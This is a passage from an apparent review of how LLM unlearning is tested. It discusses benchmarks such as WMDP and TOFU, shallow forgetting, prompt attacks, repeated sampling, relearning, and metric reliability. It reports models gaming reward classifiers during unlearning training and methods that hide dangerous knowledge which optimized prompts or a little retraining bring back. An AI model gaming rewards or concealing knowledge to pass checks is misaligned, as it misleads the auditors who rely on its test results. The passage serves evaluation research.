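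They then repeated this across the benchmark, with 10% of the authors to be forgotten, and measured how closely the reply to each retain question matched the true answer when the question was asked alone and when it was in a pair. Preference optimization and ECO did well on single questions but much worse on pairs, mostly because both tended to treat the entire prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent, the older method that lowers the probability of the forget texts, did about equally well in both conditions. Its score on single questions was the lowest of the three, so a developer using the standard test would have ranked it last, even though its behaviour changed least when the questions were paired.

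When a model did not answer in two parts, Thaker and colleagues scored its whole reply as the answer to the retain question. This makes no difference for a blanket refusal, but it could lower the measured match somewhat for a rambling reply.

Their experiment on WMDP made an even smaller change. They took the MMLU questions that a model should still answer and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term is common in the material that WMDP models should forget. They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the new option might have been correct. The remaining questions kept the right answer, with its wording unchanged.

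The original Zephyr-7B generally did better after the swap, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 points across MMLU, to a level close to guessing, and by nearly 30 on college biology. The drops were smaller for college chemistry and for virology, where RMU had already done badly. Thaker and colleagues also tested RMU with targeted latent adversarial training, which is meant to make the unlearning more robust. This version did worse than guessing in every subject they tested.

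RMU does not use the test questions, so no item had leaked into it. The most likely explanation is that it taught the model to break down whenever certain terms appear. This behavior does not lower the model's score on the standard suite, because the retain questions rarely contain those terms. A test's structure can therefore influence a method even if no one studies the test, because researchers keep the methods that score well on it.

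Thaker and colleagues stress that none of these changes was an attack. They assumed the weakest adversary they considered reasonable, a well-meaning user who asks ordinary questions on the benchmark's topic. They ruled out nonsense strings, translation, prompts refined by an optimizer and any access to the model's parameters. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to stop someone who is trying to extract the information.

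Language models' general sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the failures in the swap experiment, because the same change did not hurt the original model. The control for the paired questions is weaker. The retrained model handled the example that Thaker and colleagues print, but their quantitative comparison covers only the three unlearning methods.

Benchmarks still seem to use much the same structure. In August 2026, the abstract of *ConceptGuard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for context-dependent unlearning, described current approaches as relying on non-overlapping forget and retain sets.

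### Choosing the forget data with the test in view

In the experiments described so far, knowledge of the test affected a filter or the choice of method. It can also affect which texts a developer uses for unlearning. If a songwriter asks a company to stop its model from reciting a song, someone has to find the particular passages for the unlearning method to work on. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied this step using CleanSlate, a benchmark they built with 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100.

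The step is difficult because well-known words are repeated in many places. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" turn up in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A song can also contain words older than the song itself, as in "Red Terror" by The Weeknd, which quotes a poem from 1910.

CleanSlate shows a model 100 characters of a work and computes the probability it gives to the next 100. If that probability is at least 0.001, the model counts as able to recite the passage. Each unlearning request names 50 works. The model should lose the ability to recite those, keep it for all other works, and still answer factual questions about the contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

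Jha and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the forget data. One used three ordinary search tools to find matching text in large training collections. The other, an "evaluation-aware" selector, took all the passages that the test would use. They included this selector to examine the evaluation, not as a practical method. With SimNPO as the unlearning method, averaged over six models, the search tools cut the number of recitable passages in the requested works by only 20% to 22%, while the evaluation-aware selector cut it by 99.4%.

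It also cut the number of recitable passages in works that nobody had asked to remove by 86.3%. Accuracy on the factual questions fell by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 21.9 for Qwen3-8B. Scores on six tests of general ability fell by 5.5 points on average. The worst losses were on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points.

Jha and colleagues also gave the same forget data to other unlearning methods, using three of the models, and the results complicate the conclusion that using the test passages caused the damage.

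| Forget data chosen by | Unlearning method | Fewer recitable passages in requested works | Fewer recitable passages in other works | Average change in general ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The test's own passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
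| The test's own passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The test's own passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With UNDIAL, which adjusts the probabilities the model learns to assign to words, unlearning passages found by keyword search damaged the other works almost as much as unlearning the test's own passages. None of the combinations was selective. Strong suppression seems to damage other works however the data is chosen. The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more training steps, so comparing selectors does not isolate the effect of seeing the test.

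The experiment still shows what a test suite can miss. When UNDIAL used the test's own passages, an auditor who checked only the requested works would have seen complete success, and one who also checked general ability would have seen no harm. Only the questions about other songs and books revealed a loss. A company might not mind this particular loss, since reciting other people's lyrics is itself a legal risk, but it shows that the method affected more than the requested works.

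### What a developer may legitimately know

A developer has to know something about what the auditor will check, so a rule against all such knowledge would be useless. The knowledge is about the subject, rather than the test, if it would still help after the auditor rewrote every question and kept the scope the same.

The topic line in ECO's classifier fails this check completely. The name filter partly passes, because a list of names remains useful when the questions change. But the filter would miss a question about the genre of "the author born in Astana in 1952" if the reply didn't give the name either. A classifier trained on a wide range of real requests could pass.

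So a filter that works in deployment is not necessarily a cheat. Thaker and colleagues consider filters reasonable where users reach the model only through a company's servers, and say filtering may work better there than changing the model. They warn that requiring every method to ignore the type of question would exclude some very effective ones. But like Yoon and colleagues, they would not call filtering unlearning when the aim is only to block a topic.

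The filter becomes misleading when it is certified for more protection than it provides. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts suppression of outputs on the lowest of three levels of unlearning. At that level, the protection holds under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the parameters could bypass ECO's classifier, and that they did not design it to withstand determined attackers. Such a system could fairly be certified for non-disclosure, provided that the certificate covers the filter along with the model and lapses if the company releases the model without the filter.

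Developers need to read the published scope to do the work, so reading it is not leakage. But many benchmarks never state the scope apart from the test. TOFU gives the developer the exact data to forget, while RWKU gives only a celebrity's name and requires the model to forget that person but keep facts about closely related people and things. Thaker and colleagues point out that developers in this position may have to learn the boundary from the test questions. The boundary can also be unclear. RMU scored 25.9% on college virology, which WMDP counts among the subjects to retain, but a model that has really lost expert knowledge of dangerous viruses might be expected to do worse on it. A written scope would have to specify how much worse is acceptable.

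When a request is to stop reciting a text, its scope and the test items are practically the same. CleanSlate's test passages are slices of the songs and books named in the request, so any developer with those texts can produce them. The auditor can vary the length of the slices or ask for the words in another way, but cannot hide the test's content from the developer. Checking other works that the developer did not expect to be tested is a more useful safeguard.

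The facts to be forgotten are easier to separate from the format of the questions. A forum post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes experiments in which the unlearning data contained all of these facts but not the test's multiple-choice format. The post calls this more realistic and reports that it mostly left the conclusions unchanged. An auditor could give developers a full list of the facts and no sample questions.

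Many developers will still want sample questions, and an auditor can legitimately provide them by releasing a validation split, a set of questions meant for tuning. If the final test uses different questions, a developer who tries 65 candidates on the validation split can overfit only that split, and the winner's final score will not benefit from the same luck. EvoMU had no such separation on WMDP. The papers on PKU-SafeRLHF show that releasing separate questions is not enough if researchers are free to ignore them, so the auditor would have to run the final test.

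A validation split reveals the final test's format and structure if the auditor draws both from the same pool. ECO's classifier would have passed such a test, since it made no mistakes on thousands of new questions with the same topic line. Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several formats and hold back questions in formats that developers have not seen. For instance, an auditor might release multiple-choice questions for tuning, then test with prompts that require short written answers, some involving both forget and retain material. Tuning on the released questions would then help developers only as far as the forgetting carried over to the new ones.

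## Forgetting that reaches only the known probes

An auditor who lets developers tune on multiple-choice questions and then tests in other formats is trying to catch shallow forgetting, in which the model fails the known probes but people can still get at the knowledge in some other way. Forgetting can fall short in breadth, which is how many ways of asking fail to draw out the knowledge, or in depth, which is whether the knowledge stays gone when somebody changes the model itself, for example by training it a little further.

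| | Not deep: the knowledge returns after a little more training | Deep: the knowledge stays gone |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: only some ways of asking fail | A model that picks wrong letters on multiple-choice virology questions but can still explain the right answers | A model that has permanently lost the contents of ten virology articles but not the rest of the virology in the scope |
| Broad: every ordinary way of asking fails | A model that changes the subject whenever viruses come up | A model retrained from scratch without any of the virology |

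New questions can expose both of the narrow models. They cannot separate the two broad ones, because a model that withholds a whole subject under every ordinary question will answer new forget questions as badly as the old ones and so pass the test. Questions measure only breadth, no matter how many the auditor writes or how well it hides them. To measure depth, the auditor has to change the model or examine its internal workings.

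Other papers classify unlearning differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, defines three levels. At the middle level, unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model, but people can still partly recover it. At the top level, the model matches a retrained one in its internal workings as well as its answers, which the survey calls an open challenge for large language models. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses "deep unlearning" in a different sense, to mean that nobody can infer the fact from what the model still knows. On the axes used here, that counts as breadth, because asking for related facts and combining them is another way of asking for the fact itself.

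### Changing the wording

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that existing benchmarks miss knowledge that comes back under paraphrased or indirect questions. They see this as a generalization problem. Forgetting has to extend from the training prompts to every other way of asking for the same facts, without spreading to the far larger set of facts the model should keep.

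Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, with prompts that an adversary might try. They concluded that neither truly unlearned, and that further training on harmless data brought the harmful capabilities back. They suspected that such methods mainly suppress knowledge at output.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, applied those prompts to eight unlearning methods on three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They asked each of WMDP's biology questions in several versions, some with five worked examples, some reworded or translated, and others with irrelevant text in front.

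Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the original questions correctly before unlearning. Two methods, RMU and ELM (which trains a model to respond as a novice in the subject would), each reduced this to about 30%, so they looked equally good on the standard test. But one of the prompt changes raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, while none of them changed the RMU model's accuracy much. WMDP has almost 1,300 biology questions, so chance would typically move a score by only one or two points. ELM showed the same weakness in all three model families.

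Most of the other methods were also robust. Four of the robust methods, including TAR, had lowered the models' scores on a short version of MMLU. Jang and colleagues suggest that these methods' robustness may partly reflect a general loss of ability in the models.

They also looked at how the models failed. The RMU model gave a valid answer, one of the letters A to D, to only 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were right. Jang and colleagues credited every invalid reply with the guessing rate of 25%, so the overall score was roughly

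0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%.

The ELM model replied with a valid letter 90% of the time and was right about 30% of the time. The RMU model also scored about 30% but behaved quite differently, and its accuracy was higher than that on the questions it answered.

Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. The classifiers could not recover the answers from the RMU model, but they could from the ELM model once the irrelevant text was present. Jang and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU removes knowledge and ELM hides it. The conclusion about ELM is convincing. For RMU, the result shows that the forgetting holds across more kinds of test, but the paper did not test the model after further training.

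Switching languages can also get around unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that forgetting in one language does not necessarily transfer to others, and may even reinforce harmful content in them. An English-only test suite would not detect this, however many new English questions were added.

### Written answers instead of letters

A multiple-choice score shows whether a model picked the right option, but chatbot users want written answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied twelve unlearning methods to WMDP's biosecurity material, then asked the test questions with and without answer options. A separate language model judged whether each open-ended reply implied the correct answer. Before unlearning, the model's replies did so for 70% of the questions.

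NPO and RMU scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28% and 27% correct. On open questions, NPO's replies implied the right answer 2% of the time and RMU's 16%. ELM did worst of the twelve at 38%, which fits what Jang and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues repeated the scoring with a larger judge and with GPT-4o-mini, and the pattern stayed the same.

NPO's replies make its 2% less impressive as a sign of forgetting. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the model repeats a meaningless string of characters. They found that NPO had pushed the scores of all four answer letters down to similarly low levels, so its wrong choices reflected a general breakdown, while RMU had mostly changed the letters' ranking. NPO also scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% for RMU, and did much worse than RMU on open tests of following instructions and mathematics.

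An open question can reveal knowledge that a multiple-choice question missed, but a low score on either format doesn't show why the model failed. The auditor also has to ask for written answers on subjects the model was meant to retain. If those are nonsense too, the model has lost more than its knowledge of pathogens.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmark runs record one answer per question, usually from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Deployed chatbots commonly choose at random among the likely tokens, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

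Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, introduced a measure of what repeated asking can reveal. Someone asks a question k times, and a scoring rule gives each answer a value S between 0, for no leak, and 1, for a full match with the forgotten answer. Then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the most revealing answer. If every answer either leaks or does not, this is simply the chance of at least one leak in k tries.

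Suppose that a model gives away a forgotten phone number in 5% of its answers. The chance that k independent answers all omit it is 0.95 to the power k, so

leak@k = 1 − 0.95^k.

The chance of seeing at least one leak is 5% with one sampled answer, 40% with ten, 92% with fifty and 99.9% with 128. Greedy decoding would probably show no leak, because the most probable answer is likely to be harmless.

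An average over many questions may not rise when each question is asked more times. If a model always leaked the answer to one question in twenty and never to the other nineteen, its average would be 5% whatever the number of attempts per question, k. The increase with k shows how thinly leaks are spread across questions.

Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak, their estimate for that question is

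1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten leaks in 200 answers, it puts leak@10 at about 41%. The formula in effect averages over every possible set of k answers, which makes the estimate steadier than one based on a single set.

The table gives some of their results on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with unrestricted random sampling. An answer counts as a leak if it implies the true one.

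| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

A single answer can be misleading. LoUK leaked less than a third as often as the retrained model when asked once, but nearly as often when asked 128 times.

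Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from such increases that current unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting. That conclusion is too strong. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it reached 0.622, presumably because many facts about invented writers are easy to guess in 128 attempts. In another of their examples, from MUSE, a model retrained without a news article still produced the correct new number of a Polish bus route (669, previously 666) in one of 64 tries. NPO's leak is therefore better measured by its distance from the retrained model, which grew from 0.04 with one answer to 0.12 with 128. The leak is real, but much smaller than NPO's score of 0.745 would imply on its own.

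RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, picks out those that leak, and adds them to the forget data. It did not lower the score on the retained questions. But a model trained to suppress whatever repeated sampling brings up will naturally do well on leak@k, and RULE's score of 0.041 is far below the retrained model's.

The sampling settings also matter. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable tokens, which together made up 20% of the probability, asking a TOFU question repeatedly revealed little more than asking it once. A company that runs the model on its own servers could impose such a restriction, and the auditor should then test with the settings users get, but anyone who has the model's parameters can choose their own settings.

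### Four rewards and one benchmark

In all these experiments, models with similar scores behave differently. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) produced the differences on purpose in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. They used reinforcement learning to make models forget real people from RWKU, changed only the reward, and compared the benchmark's results with what the models wrote.

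They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to forget ten people, including Karl Marx, Serena Williams and Bruce Lee. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The four rewards were:

- Word list: 1 if the answer contains none of a list of words associated with the person, and 0 if it contains any.
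- Word list without refusals: 0 if the answer contains a listed word. Otherwise 0.4, plus up to 0.6 depending on how little the answer looks like a refusal to an automatic classifier.
- Rubric: full marks only if a language model judges that the answer gives useful information on the broader topic and nothing specific to the person. Refusals get nothing.
- Refusal: the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal. Balbastre and colleagues included this one as a contrast.

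GRPO can only reinforce what a model already does sometimes. The larger models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, nearly always answered with facts about the person, so they learned nothing in most runs. Balbastre and colleagues therefore gave the models a short round of ordinary training on broad answers before GRPO.

After training, each model answered 60 prompts per person from the fifth that had been held out. A language model that was not used to compute the rewards then labelled the answers. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model and are medians over the ten people.

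| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Answers that leaked facts about the person | Refusal or avoidance | Useful broad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Word list without refusals | −0.217 | 45.0% | 32.5% | 95.0% |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 1.7% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0% | 100% | 6.7% |

The labels overlap because "avoidance" includes moving away from the question's topic. If the question is about Bruce Lee, an answer about martial arts in general can count as both avoidance and a useful broad answer. The rubric model's 82.5% therefore does not mean that it usually refused to help.

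All four rewards lowered the forget score, as intended. The word-list model's score dropped the most, but the model still revealed facts about the person in a third of its answers. The two smallest drops were nearly identical, yet one of those models leaked facts in 45% of its answers and the other in under 2%. A regulator who saw only the forget score could not have distinguished a model that gives useful answers without leaking from one that refuses nearly everything or one that still leaks.

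At 7 billion parameters, RWKU ranked two of the models in the wrong order. The model trained to refuse did so or avoided the topic in 95% of the held-out answers and leaked in 6.7%, but its RWKU score fell by only 0.036. The model trained on the word list without refusals leaked in 36.7%, and its score fell by 0.194. One possible reason is that the training and held-out prompts were all ordinary questions, whereas RWKU also uses fill-in-the-blank items and adversarial prompts. If the refusals did not carry over to those, the model's forgetting was narrow, and the held-out questions failed to show it because they resembled the training questions.

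The models also learned to earn rewards without behaving as intended. A small model rewarded partly for not refusing responded to a question about Karl Marx with several paragraphs about the rules an AI must follow, which the classifier did not recognize as a refusal. When asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, a model rewarded for refusing replied only that the method was "transformative", and the classifier accepted that as a refusal. Both are adversarial Goodhart effects that arose during training.

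Balbastre and colleagues ran each combination once per person, and the forget scores varied a lot between people. For the word-list reward, the middle half of the changes ran from −0.376 to −0.173, a range that contains the medians of the other three, so the ranking by forget score is uncertain. The difference in leakage between the rubric and the word list without refusals is much clearer, because the middle halves of those results do not overlap.

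They used greedy decoding for the held-out answers and did not test whether further training would restore the facts. Even the rubric model may still contain everything about Bruce Lee that it did before unlearning. It learned to write about something else, and would probably do so just as well in response to new questions.

### Forgetting that further training undoes

RMU is the clearest example of forgetting that is broad but shallow. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Further training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples of permitted material could hardly have taught the model the answers to almost 1,300 questions.

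Another experiment measured how much a model might learn from the extra training itself. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds the most informative words in each forget text and trains the model to make only those less likely. Hu and colleagues tested it on TOFU by retraining unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forget questions. The average probability that the models gave to the true answers across the whole forget set rose by 0.67 for RMU, 0.47 for NPO and 0.15 for SHRED. It rose by 0.05 after the same training for a model that had never seen the forget data, so the 40 examples alone explain only a small part of the recovery in RMU and NPO. Hu and colleagues say that RMU and NPO began near zero, but their main results give both much higher scores, so the relearning test presumably used differently tuned versions.

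SHRED may also come closest to forgetting that is deep but narrow. It works on words in the forget texts, so, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot remove a concept that never appears there. The articles that come with WMDP do not mention every concept in its questions. SHRED might therefore permanently remove the contents of the articles from a model but leave much of the dangerous subject.

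An unlearning method that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another. Fan and colleagues retrained their twelve models either on the forget data or on unrelated tasks such as mathematics problems. Retraining on the forget data undid more of the unlearning overall. NPO and similar methods generally withstood it better than RMU, but when models were retrained on unrelated tasks and tested with multiple-choice questions, NPO was less robust than RMU. Companies routinely adapt models to new tasks, so they could undo the unlearning unintentionally.

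### When the test supplies the knowledge

Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, object to failing every model that yields the knowledge in a stress test, though the recovery experiments seem to justify this strict rule. They accept that the five-example result points to weak unlearning. But they argue that many tests of this kind put information into the model or reward it for picking up irrelevant cues, so the test itself may cause the failure.

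Feng and colleagues' best evidence comes from Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never encountered its invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about those authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, even though learning facts about one author should not help it answer questions about another. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option. An auditor who retrained an unlearned model on TOFU's retain set and saw its forget score recover could mistake the effect of such patterns for returning memory.

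Prompts can add information too. One common attack uses an optimizer to find a string of 100 tokens which, placed before every question, makes an unlearned model answer again. Feng and colleagues compared how much information such a string can hold with how much the answers require. The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Each four-option answer takes two bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about

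1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

In principle, the string has room for the answers. To test whether it could hold them in practice, they trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimized a string on that copy using seven of the questions. When they placed the string before the questions for the ordinary model, which had not been trained on them, the model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

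This second demonstration is weaker than the first because the ordinary model was not known to be ignorant of biology, as Phi-1.5 was of TOFU. It may have known more than its 39.9% showed, and the string may have helped it use that knowledge. The string had room for the answers, but the optimizer worked with only seven questions and had little opportunity to encode answers to the other 1,300. Still, the experiment shows that a model nobody has unlearned can gain 14 points after such an attack, so the gain alone does not prove that unlearning left knowledge behind.

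The format can distort a stress test just as it distorts an ordinary one. With an optimized string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when Feng and colleagues took its most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when they had it write the answer out. Further training, especially of models unlearned with NPO, restored the ability to choose the right letter without making the right answer text correspondingly more probable. Restoring the knowledge also took fewer examples when the extra training used the same format as the unlearning. A tester who knows how the developer did the unlearning will therefore get a more alarming result than one who does not.

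Some evidence for leftover knowledge holds up against this objection. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid the problem. They trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asked about other facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. This recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on information from their original training. Shared patterns in the questions might explain some of that recovery, but hardly most of it.

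### What a pass or a fail supports

If a model passes tests that use reworded questions, written answers and repeated sampling, the auditor can say that people who ask in those ways are unlikely to get the knowledge from the model in its present state. As with filters, that may be enough to certify non-disclosure while the model stays on the company's servers, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone.

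Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model has kept information when the test itself supplied little of it. If a plain question gets the model to recite an unguessable fact, such as a phone number, the number is in the model, though it may have come from permitted data. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend testing for memorised text, for example by checking whether a prompt much shorter than the text can make the model reproduce it. They consider a positive result strong evidence that the information is still there, and a negative one inconclusive.

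An auditor who uses an optimized prompt or extra training needs a control. The simplest is to apply the same prompt or training to a model known to lack the knowledge and count only the difference. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, this leaves 0.42 of NPO's 0.47 rise unexplained by the new examples. No such model exists for the dangerous knowledge in WMDP, but the auditor can follow Deeb and Roger and test only facts that the extra training could not have revealed. Feng and colleagues also propose setting a fixed limit on how much information a test may supply and reporting results separately for each answer format.

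An auditor who ignored this could fail the wrong models. On TOFU, a maximum passing score of 0.6 for leak@128 would reject the model retrained without the data, which scores 0.622, and approve BLUR-NPO, which scores 0.552. This threshold would reward the same overshoot as EvoMU's selection score.

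## Whether a wider or better chosen suite resists the pressure

An auditor could respond to bad thresholds and narrow tests by publishing a better suite, either with more tests, so that a model has to fail in more ways at once, or with only the metrics that have proved reliable. Researchers have begun to check the metrics, mostly on TOFU, where they can easily train models with or without the invented facts.

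### How to test a metric

*OpenUnlearning* set the pattern for this work. It examined 12 metrics on TOFU-10% with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and scored each metric separately for faithfulness and robustness.

Faithfulness is how well a metric separates models that learned the forget data from models that never did. The team trained 30 of each. Some models in the first group learned the facts from reworded answers or long biographies, and some in the second learned wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities, so that differences in the style of the training data alone could not produce a high score. The faithfulness score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the metric rates a random model from the first group as having more knowledge than a random model from the second. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than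 chance.

Robustness is whether the metric's verdict survives changes to the model. For this the team used about 400 unlearned models from eight methods, leaving out any that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness or that the metric did not count as unlearned. They then changed the models in two ways:

- Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, here in 4 bits, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. The score drops if the metric finds more knowledge afterwards than before.
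- Relearning trains the model on the forget data for one pass. Any model would learn something from this, so the score compares the unlearned model's gain with a retrained model's. If the metric rises by 0.4 for the unlearned model and 0.2 for the retrained one, the score is 0.5.

The team combined the scores with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays closer to the lower of two numbers than an ordinary average does. Their best metric was extraction strength, which measures how little of the true answer a model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. It scored 0.95 for quantization and 0.68 for relearning, so its robustness was

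2 × 0.95 × 0.68 / (0.95 + 0.68) = 0.79.

Its faithfulness was 0.92, which gives an overall score of

2 × 0.92 × 0.79 / (0.92 + 0.79) = 0.85.

Min-K++, a membership inference metric, scored worst, at 0.61. All four membership inference metrics separated the two groups of models fairly well, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93, but their robustness was only 0.48 to 0.57.

Min-K++'s score of 0.61 is lower than a metric would get if it gave every model the same number. Such a metric would have a faithfulness of 0.5 and, since nothing could change its output, a robustness of 1. The formula would combine these into a score of 0.67.

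*OpenUnlearning* suggests using quantization and relearning tests in a final audit before release rather than in routine development. Both require access to the parameters, which an auditor may not have, and relearning also requires further training. Goodhart's law provides another reason, because developers have less chance to tune a model against a test they seldom run.

### Where the rankings agree

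Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise with 20 metrics. They again used 30 models trained with the data and 30 trained without it, and added 150 unlearned models from eight methods. Their own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), uses the model's internal activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise recommends comparing a model's internal activations as well as its outputs with those of a retrained model.

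Activation patching means copying the activations from one layer of a model into another model while both process the same text. In UDS, the receiving model is the original, which still contains the facts to be forgotten. Lee and colleagues first copy in activations from a retrained model and measure how far the log-probability of the true answer drops. A large drop marks a layer where the original holds knowledge that the retrained model lacks. They then do the same with the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the knowledge, the drop should be about as large.

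One of their examples is the fact that an invented author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's by 0.299. The ratio is 0.23, so unlearning had erased less than a quarter of what that layer held. The score across all the relevant layers was 0.21, where 0 means intact and 1 means erased as thoroughly as in the retrained model. The logit lens, a simpler method that translates each layer's activations directly into words, gave the same fact a score of 0.80. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can distort the activations so much that the lens no longer decodes them correctly, although the original model still can.

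UDS came first overall with 0.95. The logit lens came second with 0.90, despite its mistake on that fact. Extraction strength came third and was the best of the metrics that use only a model's outputs. CKA, which measures how similar two models' activations are, came last with 0.05.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. Seven metrics appear in all three studies, and the table also includes extraction strength.

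| Metric | Text models, 2025 | Text models, 2026 | Image-and-text model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the true answer) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Membership inference: LOSS | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Membership inference: ZLib | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
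| Membership inference: Min-K | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Membership inference: Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The studies agree that Min-K++ is the weakest of these four membership tests, and the two text studies agree on extraction strength, but they agree on little else. Lee and colleagues ranked ROUGE 17th of 20, while Chen and colleagues ranked it second of 13, behind BLEU, another measure of word overlap.

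Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies defined robustness. *OpenUnlearning* penalised a metric only when its score showed too much knowledge returning. Lee and colleagues also penalised it for moving too far the other way, because a quantized model may write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. The relearning score for ROUGE was 0.48 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, and for the truth ratio it was 0.43 and 0.23. The two studies also used different sets of unlearned models, so the difference in formula may not explain the whole drop. It cannot explain why Chen and colleagues scored ROUGE higher than *OpenUnlearning* did, since both used the one-sided version.

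An auditor could reasonably put extraction strength in a suite for text models. But choosing metrics for an image model from the text rankings, or the reverse, would be a guess. UDS has the best results, but Lee and colleagues both designed it and tested it, and only on TOFU. Its scale also requires a retrained model. Without one, they could still rank the 150 unlearned models in almost the same order, but they had no fixed point for setting a pass mark.

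### When the metric starts to count

All three studies are open to the same objection, which has four steps:

1. Researchers measured each metric's faithfulness on models that nobody had built to do well on it.
2. Once a metric has a pass mark, developers will choose or train models to do well on it.
3. Such models may hide knowledge from that metric without losing it.
4. The faithfulness that researchers measured therefore need not hold for the models that developers submit.

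The first step is, if anything, understated. None of the 60 models in the text studies' faithfulness tests had gone through unlearning. They had either learned the data or not, and telling those apart is easier than telling a model that has lost the data from one that still holds it but doesn't output it. The robustness tests did use unlearned models, and some of the unlearning methods directly lower the probability of the true answer, which is one of the metrics. But nobody had tuned those models to pass the tests of extraction strength or UDS.

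Researchers are already taking the second step. Lee and colleagues suggest a UDS threshold of 0.77 for calling a model erased, and recommend adding UDS to the formula developers use to choose their settings. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) introduces a measure of how slowly a model relearns forgotten data and makes that measure the goal of unlearning.

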